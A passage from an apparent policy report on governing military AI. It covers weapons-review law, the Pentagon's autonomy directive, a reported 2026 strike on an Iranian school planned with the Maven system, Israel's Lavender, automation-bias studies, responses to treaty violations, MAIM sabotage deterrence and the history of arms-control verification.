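The time gained is limited in any case. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the bills before Congress would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. If the computing power needed to train a large model to a given level of performance halved every nine months, as it did for image recognition in the 2010s, a state could train the same model after 18 months with a quarter of the chips. The state would still be behind the leaders, who benefit from the same progress, but many military uses don't require a leading model.

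The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, says broad export restrictions increase demand for Chinese chips, while looser ones let smugglers divert more. It argues that reliable location checks would resolve this dilemma by letting the United States sell more chips to more countries and pursue only the chips that go missing. This is reasonable for buyers in Malaysia or Brazil, if the checks work as well as the group hopes. It doesn't help with China, because the United States objects to China having the chips at all, not just to smuggling.

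The larger problem for norms on military AI is that current export controls don't depend on a state's conduct. China would face the same chip licences whether or not it required a person to approve every drone strike, so the licences give it no reason to adopt that rule. The RAND paper suggests that exporters instead sell the chips and verify how buyers use them, rather than refuse sales to whole countries. A state that accepted the checks would then gain something by complying. But the checks would apply to data centres, not drones, and most of the hardware needed for them has not yet been built.

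## How do armed forces check their own systems?

Armed forces can read their systems' code, test their weapons and question their officers, which outside inspectors can't do. They use that access most thoroughly before they field a weapon, when lawyers and testers have time. Checks during a war are weaker, and they failed in Iran in February 2026, when American missiles destroyed a school at a site that an American analyst had flagged as changed seven years earlier. Most of what outsiders know about that failure comes from leaks.

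### Lawyers before fielding

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires more than 170 states to review the legality of new weapons. Researchers usually count no more than about 20 known to do so regularly. The true number may be higher, because the protocol doesn't require a state to publish a review or even to say that it carried one out. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own policy.

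A reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and contain its effects. The answers for a rifle stay the same over time, but for the two-mode drone, the answer to the third question depends on how often the software mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, which varies with the landscape and the software version. The reviewing lawyer therefore needs the engineers' test results. Article 36 sets no maximum error rate, so two honest reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same results.

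If the drone kept learning in the field, it would soon differ from the weapon that the lawyer approved. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the network before fielding and retraining it only at base, but each retrained version may still behave differently. The protocol doesn't define how much change makes a weapon new, and a force that updates its drones every week can hardly conduct a full review each time. Instead, the lawyer could approve a range of test results, and the force could repeat the tests after each update. The lawyer would review the drone again only if a result fell outside the range or the engineers added a new kind of target.

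Decision-support software may go unreviewed. Article 36 covers a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree about whether a program that only proposes targets counts as one.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy

The US Department of Defense has a second check for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That does not mean a person must approve each strike. For the two-mode drone, the process would run as follows:

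1. **Classify the weapon.** The drone's second mode makes it autonomous. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected.
2. **Look for an exemption.** Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, but only if they have no autonomous mode. So are supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, such as the Phalanx, and systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means such as jamming against equipment. The drone doesn't qualify, even if its owner never intends to use the second mode.
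3. **Get approval to develop it.** Two under secretaries, for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. The drone's sponsors have to show that it will keep to the time and area the commander intends, and otherwise break off or ask for instructions. They also need safeguards against failure and tampering, a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
4. **Get approval to field it.** The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The sponsors now have to produce realistic test results, training, procedures, controls that operators can understand and a final legal review.
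5. **Return after major changes.** Testers must examine the drone again when its software changes. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings become substantially different from those already approved, it goes back to the senior officials.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

This process would catch the second mode, and it deals with updates more explicitly than Article 36 does. But the directive contains no figures for acceptable errors and doesn't cover software that only proposes targets. The Pentagon also doesn't publish a list of the weapons it has approved or refused.

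The directive was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI's contract cited the 2023 version, but the policy around it had loosened. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by roughly half. In July he allowed colonels and navy captains to buy and test small drones themselves. The January 2026 memorandum that introduced the "any lawful use" rule also created a board with the power to waive requirements not set by statute. Because the directive is not a statute, the board could in principle waive parts of it without amending it.

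Britain is bound by Article 36, and military lawyers carry out its reviews. The government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any, but it has declined to adopt a working definition of them, which a House of Lords committee criticised in 2023. Britain therefore has no equivalent of the American test for which weapons need senior approval. But the defence ministry's rules of November 2024 cover all its AI, not just weapons. Each defence organisation has to name a senior officer responsible for AI and assess the ethical risks of its projects, so a program that proposes targets would face a check in Britain that the American directive doesn't require.

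### From target list to strike

Once a war begins, different people do the checking. Rules of engagement specify who may order an attack, on what and under what circumstances, and they could forbid using the drone's second mode near a town. Analysts assemble a file on each proposed target. Other staff check the target against a no-strike list of places such as hospitals and schools, and estimate how many civilians the attack would harm. A lawyer advises the commander, who decides whether to attack, and analysts later assess what the strike hit.

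Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the American military checks fixed targets. It draws them from lists compiled over decades, and reviewers look at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If anyone had identified the building in Minab as a school, it would have come off the list.

These checks are less independent than they appear because they rely on the same target file. If the file describes a school as a naval facility, the school won't be on the no-strike list, and the estimate of civilian harm will leave out the pupils. The lawyer and the commander will then see a lawful target with low expected civilian harm.

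*Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) collects suggestions for stronger checks from 47 military, legal, technical and other experts. The experts recommend writing limits on AI into rules of engagement, auditing systems continuously, and designing displays that show users when something isn't working. They also warn against reducing people's role to "a veto or nominal approval". These suggestions are expert opinion and don't measure how many errors each practice would prevent.

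### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was once inside the base's perimeter, but a wall had separated the two by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website.

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the school. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. An Iranian prosecutor gave a total of 156, lower than the figures state media first reported.

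American forces had planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports, suggests targets and helps staff choose weapons for them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Leaks describe failures at almost every stage. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation of the databases. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, covers the commanders and the inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation.

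| Check | What reportedly happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the target file | An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, in a tool with no link to the main target database | The Decoder |
| Warnings about old data | Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" | Cohen |
| Vetting the intelligence, an optional step | Unclear whether anyone did it | The Decoder |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | None took place; the regional command's team had shrunk from ten people to one | Erfan |
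| Maven | Some staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't | Erfan |
| Full intelligence review after the strike | Nobody had ordered one by early July | Cohen |

The main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries. In 2020, GAO, Congress's audit agency, pointed out long-standing deficiencies, and the replacement is years late.

Most of this comes from unnamed officials, and their accounts don't fully agree. CNN's sources describe built-in warnings about old data, while Bloomberg's describe software that failed to raise an alarm. Both could be right if the warnings indicated only that a file was old and staff expected Maven to detect that this particular building had changed.

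### How much was the software to blame?

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed human analysts, who had misclassified the building years earlier. An internet search or a comparison of satellite images might have revealed the mistake, so on this view more AI would have helped. Albergotti wrote in March, before most of the leaks, but later reporting supports his account of where the error began. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, since the reported findings list excessive reliance on AI as one of several causes.

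Claude's role is also disputed. The Decoder reports that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. No published evidence shows that Claude proposed the school as a target.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. If that accurately describes the product, officers were relying on a check that nobody had built. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers missed, according to Erfan. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

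Maven's clearest contribution was to shorten the preparation of targets from hours to minutes, which made careful review harder but not impossible. If each of the 1,000 targets needed half an hour of a specialist's time, the review would take 500 hours. A team of 32 could finish that in two eight-hour days, and a team of ten in just over six. At the same time, the Pentagon was cutting its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20.

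As far as anyone knows, the attack also complied with the rule that a person must approve every strike. A Tomahawk cruise missile doesn't choose its own target, and officers approved the target list. A tamper-evident record of the order would have shown nothing improper. To prevent this kind of error, a rule on human control would also have to cover the information the approver sees, for example by setting a maximum age for satellite images.

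### What the inquiries found

A preliminary Pentagon inquiry had concluded by 11 March that the United States was at fault and that outdated data might explain the strike. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed this with its own sources. A general from outside US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, then investigated. Lawmakers say he delivered a first version of his report in April. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded only that the strike "correlated" with an American missile.

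The report was still unpublished on 26 November. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites Bloomberg's account that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November elections. President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, said in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

Central Command also restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, according to Cohen's sources, although commanders who were still bombing Iran could have learned from the interviews. A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry replaced the usual intelligence review and that the delay arose because the mistakes went back years. That is possible, but Cohen's sources describe another motive. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated"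 Iran's nuclear facilities. Its director later lost his job, and one source said that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat. An internal check is much less useful if the people who run it fear that reporting bad news will harm their careers.

The only public official findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported in September. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the base had gone astray. Its investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). As a result, they could establish what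 the missiles hit much more firmly than what the officers knew.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The faulty file in Minab described a building, while Lavender, the Israeli military's system in Gaza, dealt with people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

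The sources also said that the military had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was correct about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. Confirming that a target was male could catch a case in which a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not one in which a civilian man shared a militant's name or behaved in a way the software associated with militants. At 20 seconds a name, one officer would have needed about 206 hours to check the entire list.

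The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets legal requirements. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a formal duty to examine each target doesn't show how long officers spent doing so. The military has not released its own review times or error rates, and no outsider has been able to check Abraham's figures against its records.

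### How readily do people defer to a machine?

Experiments suggest that Abraham's account is plausible, although few involve soldiers. In the experiment closest to targeting, published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, volunteers had to distinguish enemies from civilians in briefly shown images. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decisions, including decisions to kill, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50.

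Two more recent experiments found the same tendency elsewhere:

- In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. One group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored about 73 percent, against 85 percent for the group with sound advice.
- In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems and could consult an AI assistant. Compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Rewards and immediate feedback improved the scores but did not remove the effect.

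A very accurate system could still reduce the total number of errors, because people in the 2026 study gained more when the assistant was right than they lost when it was wrong. Officers with years of training may also resist bad advice better than volunteers do. But the doctors were experts too, and targeting officers often lack the immediate feedback that Shaw and Nave provided.

Human reviewers who tend to defer to the machine catch fewer errors than a planner might assume. If 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers would recognise 70 of those working alone but defer to the machine on half of the 70, they stop 35 and let 65 through. A force could measure this by inserting targets it knows to be wrong into exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject.

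### What legislatures, auditors and courts can see

Congress has more access to the American system than any foreign government does. The Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about changes to Directive 3000.09. Recent defence acts also require it to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify Congress of any waivers. These requirements cover only autonomous weapons, so they would have revealed nothing about Maven or the target list.

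After Minab, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon with questions about the strike, and the House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. In July about two dozen senators complained that they still hadn't received the findings. Letters from the minority party can't compel an answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but that generally requires the majority's support, and the majority was the president's party. Congress can also withhold money, though few members will do that to forces in combat.

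GAO's auditors can examine classified systems, and they warned about the weak database in 2020, six years before the strike. But GAO can only recommend changes. The Pentagon also has an inspector general who can investigate from within, but the president can dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025.

American courts have generally refused to judge military targeting. In 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, and the owners later sued, saying the government had wrongly linked them to terrorism. The D.C. Circuit dismissed their claims in 2010, ruling that judges may not decide whether such a strike was justified. A lawsuit over Minab is therefore unlikely to succeed. The same courts examined Claude in some detail in 2026, but only because Anthropic, an American company, had lost business and could claim that the government had violated its rights.

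A government can let outsiders investigate its armed forces, but it may take years to do so, as the Netherlands did. In June 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State explosives factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the secondary explosions killed dozens of civilians. Journalists revealed the Dutch role in 2019. An independent commission reported in January 2025 that the defence ministry had relied on American intelligence it couldn't fully check and had informed parliament inadequately. Weeks later, the ministry announced that it had found video of the strike that it had believed lost.

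## What can be done to a state that breaks the rules?

Other states can accuse a violator, suspend its rights, sanction it, leave the agreement or use force. Stronger responses usually need better proof and are riskier or more damaging for the states that use them, so a government that plans to cheat can often expect a weak response.

The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He was writing while the nuclear powers were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and he made the point again in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

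Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé was pessimistic about what could be done to a violator. Iklé thought world opinion was weak because "memory is so short", and that the injured government might care more about other policies than about punishing a violation. He distinguished restorative measures, which return the military situation to what it was before the agreement, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off. A violator that expects only restoration can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment deters better, but the injured state has to pay for more weapons and risk a faster arms race.

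### From private questions to force

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every strike, and one party suspects that another has used the two-mode drone without approval. Its options, from mildest to harshest, are:

| Response | Who may use it | Proof needed | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | Any party | A suspicion | Small, though it warns the violator |
| Public accusation | Anyone | Enough to convince other governments | May expose intelligence sources; a mistake damages credibility |
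| Suspending rights or cooperation | The parties together, under the treaty's voting rules; any state can end its own voluntary cooperation | Usually a finding by the treaty's own body | The violator may shut out inspectors |
| Sanctions | One government, a group, or the UN Security Council | Varies by country; the Council needs nine votes and no veto | Lost trade and possible retaliation |
| Countermeasures | A state injured by a breach of a legal obligation | Proof of the breach, or the user is itself breaking the law | Legal risk and possible retaliation |
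| Withdrawal | Any party, usually after a notice period | Usually just a statement of reasons | Frees the violator from the agreement too |
| Force | A state defending itself or others against an armed attack, or states the Security Council authorises | Evidence of the attack, or a Council decision | Lives, money and the risk of a wider war |

Many arms treaties provide a forum for private consultation, but military AI has no equivalent. Roberts lists several such forums, including the commission that the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972 for their first nuclear arms limits.

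A public accusation depends on the accuser's reputation. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic weapons it called "Yellow Rain" in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. It failed to prove this, and according to Roberts many allies concluded that they could not trust American evidence. He adds that other governments must also find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. They would have plenty to argue about in the case of the drone, because the accusation concerns a software setting. Sweijs and Romansky point out that a state can also present its violation as consistent with the norm, and a norm as vague as "human control" makes this easy.

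States are also less willing to impose the harsher responses when the violation is far away. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and that East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. A government far from a drone war would similarly have little reason to give up trade over an unapproved strike.

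### What the law allows

A state may always do things that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats or ending aid. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, but the law excuses it because the other state broke the law first. For example, a state might suspend landing rights that it owes the violator's airlines under an aviation treaty.

*Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the procedure for countermeasures. The injured state must first call on the violator to meet its obligations, then announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It can skip the announcement and the offer if it urgently needs to protect its rights. The countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered" and must end once the violator complies. It may not involve force or violate basic human rights. The articles are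 not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only commended them to governments' attention, but courts often rely on them.

Normally the injured state takes the countermeasures. In the drone case, the injured state is most obviously the one whose territory or people the drone attacked. The articles allow other states to take "lawful measures" in some cases, but leave open whether those include countermeasures.

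States can take countermeasures only in response to a breach of a legal obligation. They can't use them against a government for ignoring the US-led Political Declaration or the REAIM texts, which are not legally binding.

The other limit would apply even to a binding treaty. The other parties can normally suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people. If a rule requiring human approval counted as one of these provisions, a state could not drop it just because its enemy had. This would benefit civilians, but it would rule out even the restorative response that Iklé considered too weak.

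### Reparation

A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and it owes compensation if it violates the law of armed conflict. The legal scholar Pacholska therefore argues that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility, even if it complicates the prosecution of individuals. A victim doesn't have to show which programmer or officer was at fault.

The victim must show that a violation occurred. If a drone mistakes a bus for a military truck, the strike may be a lawful accident or an unlawful failure to take precautions. A research project summarised by CORDIS, the EU's research database, found that the law is unclear about the consequences of such unintended attacks. The project concluded that there is no "accountability gap" once somebody establishes a violation. Researchers at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, writing on an ICRC blog in 2023, also wanted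 states to clarify what the law permits and requires for autonomous weapons, because violations will otherwise remain hard to recognise.

Collecting compensation is difficult. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its conduct in a war, more than 22 years after Congo first sued.

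Governments sometimes pay victims' families without admitting fault. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computerised Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million but accepted no legal liability. A similar payment after a drone strike would help the families, but it would not establish what went wrong.

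### Prosecuting commanders

Prosecutors have to prove what an individual knew or intended. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime. In general, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. An operator who trusted a drone's software when it mislabelled a bus as a military truck made a mistake, and the engineer who trained the software years earlier did not choose the target.

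Test results could fill part of this gap. In the earlier hypothetical, more than half of the vehicles the software marked as military were civilian. A commander who had read that figure and still let the drone attack every marked vehicle could hardly claim to be surprised by the civilian deaths. If the figure were one in seven, a prosecutor would more likely have to argue that the commander was reckless. Some war crimes tribunals have accepted recklessness, but most lawyers think the ICC's general rule excludes it. The UN mission's finding that the United States acted recklessly in Minab might therefore not be enough for a conviction at the ICC, even if the court had jurisdiction.

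Commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes. The ICC's standard is lower here, because it covers a commander who should have known that troops under their control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. But a subordinate must have committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one. If the operator made an honest mistake, the commander may escape liability as well.

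### When cheating pays

Iklé's argument can be put in a simple formula. Cheating does not pay if

d × r × C > G

where d is the chance of detection, r is the chance that other states respond once they have detected the violation, C is what the response costs the violator, and G is what the violator gains.

A more credible threat of a response may deter violations better than improved inspection. In a hypothetical case, a government expects a 50 percent chance that a violation will be detected and, if it is, a 20 percent chance of a response. The chance of a penalty is then 10 percent, so the penalty must exceed ten times the gain to deter the violation. Perfect detection would lower that threshold to five times the gain. Keeping detection at 50 percent but raising the chance of a response to 80 percent would lower it to two and a half times.

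Under this formula, restoration deters poorly because a response that merely cancels the gain makes C equal to G, so cheating has a positive expected value unless detection and response are both certain. Secret changes to software are even harder to deter. If the chance of detecting the drone's second mode is 5 percent and the chance of a response is still 20 percent, the response deters only if the violator loses more than 100 times what it gained.

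Governments don't know these numbers, and a government that expects to lose a war may accept almost any later penalty. But the formula helps explain why responses failed in two real cases.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the US government's count; other estimates were lower. President Obama had warned Syria a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line", and he now threatened air strikes. The United States and Russia then agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat of force achieved this without an attack, presumably because Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, thought a damaging response was likely.

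Bashar al-Assad did not give up all his chemical weapons. His forces began to drop chlorine, which has ordinary civilian uses, and in April 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the government for both kinds of attack. Russia vetoed UN sanctions and later blocked the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The United States responded to the sarin attack by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase. After a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France struck three more sites. The Security Council authorised neither operation, and many lawyers considered them illegal. The OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's vote until 2021.

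The Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks in the war. It attributed about 98 percent of them to the government and dated roughly 90 percent to the period after Ghouta. By that count, the government carried out about 300 attacks after Ghouta and faced two military responses, a rate of less than 1 percent. To deter Assad, even if every attack was certain to be detected, a strike would have had to hurt him about 150 times as much as an average attack helped him. But Syrian aircraft were soon using the airbase again, and the rebels in Douma agreed to leave the day after the chemical attack.

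Both military responses followed attacks that killed dozens of people and produced widely seen images, so Assad could reasonably conclude that smaller chlorine attacks would not provoke one. Reports of chemical attacks almost stopped after the 2018 strikes, but by then his forces had retaken most of the areas where they had used chemical weapons.

French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad in November 2023. France's highest court cancelled it in July 2025 because he was still president, and therefore immune, when the judges issued it.

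### Russia's missile and the INF Treaty

In 2013 the United States privately told Russia that it suspected a Russian breach of the INF Treaty, whose ban on land-based missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres. It made the accusation public in July 2014. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the evidence came from American intelligence. The United States didn't publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017.

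In November 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained how Russia had concealed the violation. Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia said the range was only 480 kilometres and showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military officers, but the display could not prove the range. Russia also made its own accusations, including that American armed drones were banned cruise missiles.

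The United States tried most of the milder responses. The two sides met twice in the treaty's commission, and in December 2017 the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in the missile. NATO endorsed the accusation a year later. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty in August. Sixteen days later it tested a land-based cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres.

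The US withdrawal was a restorative response in Iklé's sense, and it did Russia little harm. Detection was close to certain and the United States responded, but Russia kept the missile and no longer had to hide it. Withdrawal also appealed to Washington because China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of this kind. The United States' European allies lost more, because they are within range of the Russian missiles.

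### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed deterring a state before it gains an advantage. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, could dominate its rivals. The rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage its AI projects. They could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks on training runs and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Fujimoto and Benz class MAIM as arms control, though its simplest form requires no agreement.

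Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states would try sabotage anyway, and that agreed warning steps and verification would make it less dangerous. The main trigger would be AI that develops its own successors without people. Data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, so attackers could find them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's as precedents, though North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

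Researchers at RAND raised essentially Iklé's objection to restoration. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or continues and is sabotaged. If success is worth 100 to a state, the attempt costs 10 and rivals will stop it 80 percent of the time, trying still returns 10 on average, while stopping returns nothing. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real unless sabotage does damage beyond ending the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still slow a determined state and push it towards safer methods.

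It is also unclear what would trigger a response. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, says that successful deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI already does much of the engineering of new AI. Rivals would therefore have to decide how much of that work AI could do before they responded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ambiguity can deter too. For example, nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a military response, and so far no attacker has taken the grid down.

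Even when a red line is clear, rivals may misjudge whether a state has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and Washington wrongly concluding that China is close to superintelligence. Rivals may also underestimate a state's progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power than they expected.

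The greatest danger is escalation between nuclear powers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In its model, a nuclear first strike pays only if victory is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from nuclear war and I is the cost of acting. With an invented I of 10 and D of 1,000, the threshold is about 122 if the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, but 9,100 if it has a 10 percent chance. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore discourage a first strike. The loser of an AI race would have no comparable way to retaliate, according to the model, so the threat of retaliation does not hold the leader back.

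Under MAIM, states threaten to attack a rival's AI project before the race is over instead of retaliating afterward. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if states protect their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes will be the only threat left. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, which is when a mistake would be most dangerous.

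Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives rough odds for each step of the argument: a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then sabotage American projects effectively, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but the argument does require all three steps. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues instead for making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's advances.

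Sabotage is also a poor way to enforce norms on military AI. No international rule forbids a state from training a powerful model, so the saboteur would probably be the one breaking the law. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a bid for dominance could count as an act of war, but a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The threat of sabotage would also do nothing to stop the two-mode drone, which doesn't need a large data centre.

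### What has happened to states so far

No government appears to have penalised another specifically for breaking a norm on military AI. The UN panel that described the Kargu-2 in Libya was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, which applied to the drone whether or not it chose its own targets. Western governments have sanctioned the manufacturer of Russia's Lancet drones over the invasion of Ukraine, not over the drones' autonomy. The UN mission's accusation against the United States over Minab has led to no known sanctions.

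The ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister Yoav Gallant in November 2024. The warrants mainly concern the use of starvation as a method of warfare and do not rest on the military's use of Lavender. The United States, which rejects the court's jurisdiction over Israel, responded by sanctioning the court's prosecutor and several of its judges.

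## When have states accepted verification?

States have accepted inspections mostly for weapons that were large enough to count and that outsiders could examine without learning many other secrets. Inspection agreements were fairly common around the end of the Cold War and have been rare since. Most military AI is hard to count and risky to show to a rival.

### Two centuries of agreements

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, maintained at Uppsala University in Sweden, is a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 the centre gave about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students two days to search it for lessons about AI. Their counts are useful but preliminary, because two days isn't long enough to check how every treaty was coded.

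*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. At the second-highest, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, parties can raise concerns but have no binding procedure. The lowest level has no oversight, and it contains nearly 40 percent of the agreements, more than any other level. On this scale, the CCW's mines protocol would be at the second-highest level because its parties file annual reports, and the 2019 guiding principles on autonomous weapons would be at the lowest.

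States concluded 17 agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026. Two months later, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) noted that nothing had replaced it. The two countries had suspended the treaty's inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia later refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty.

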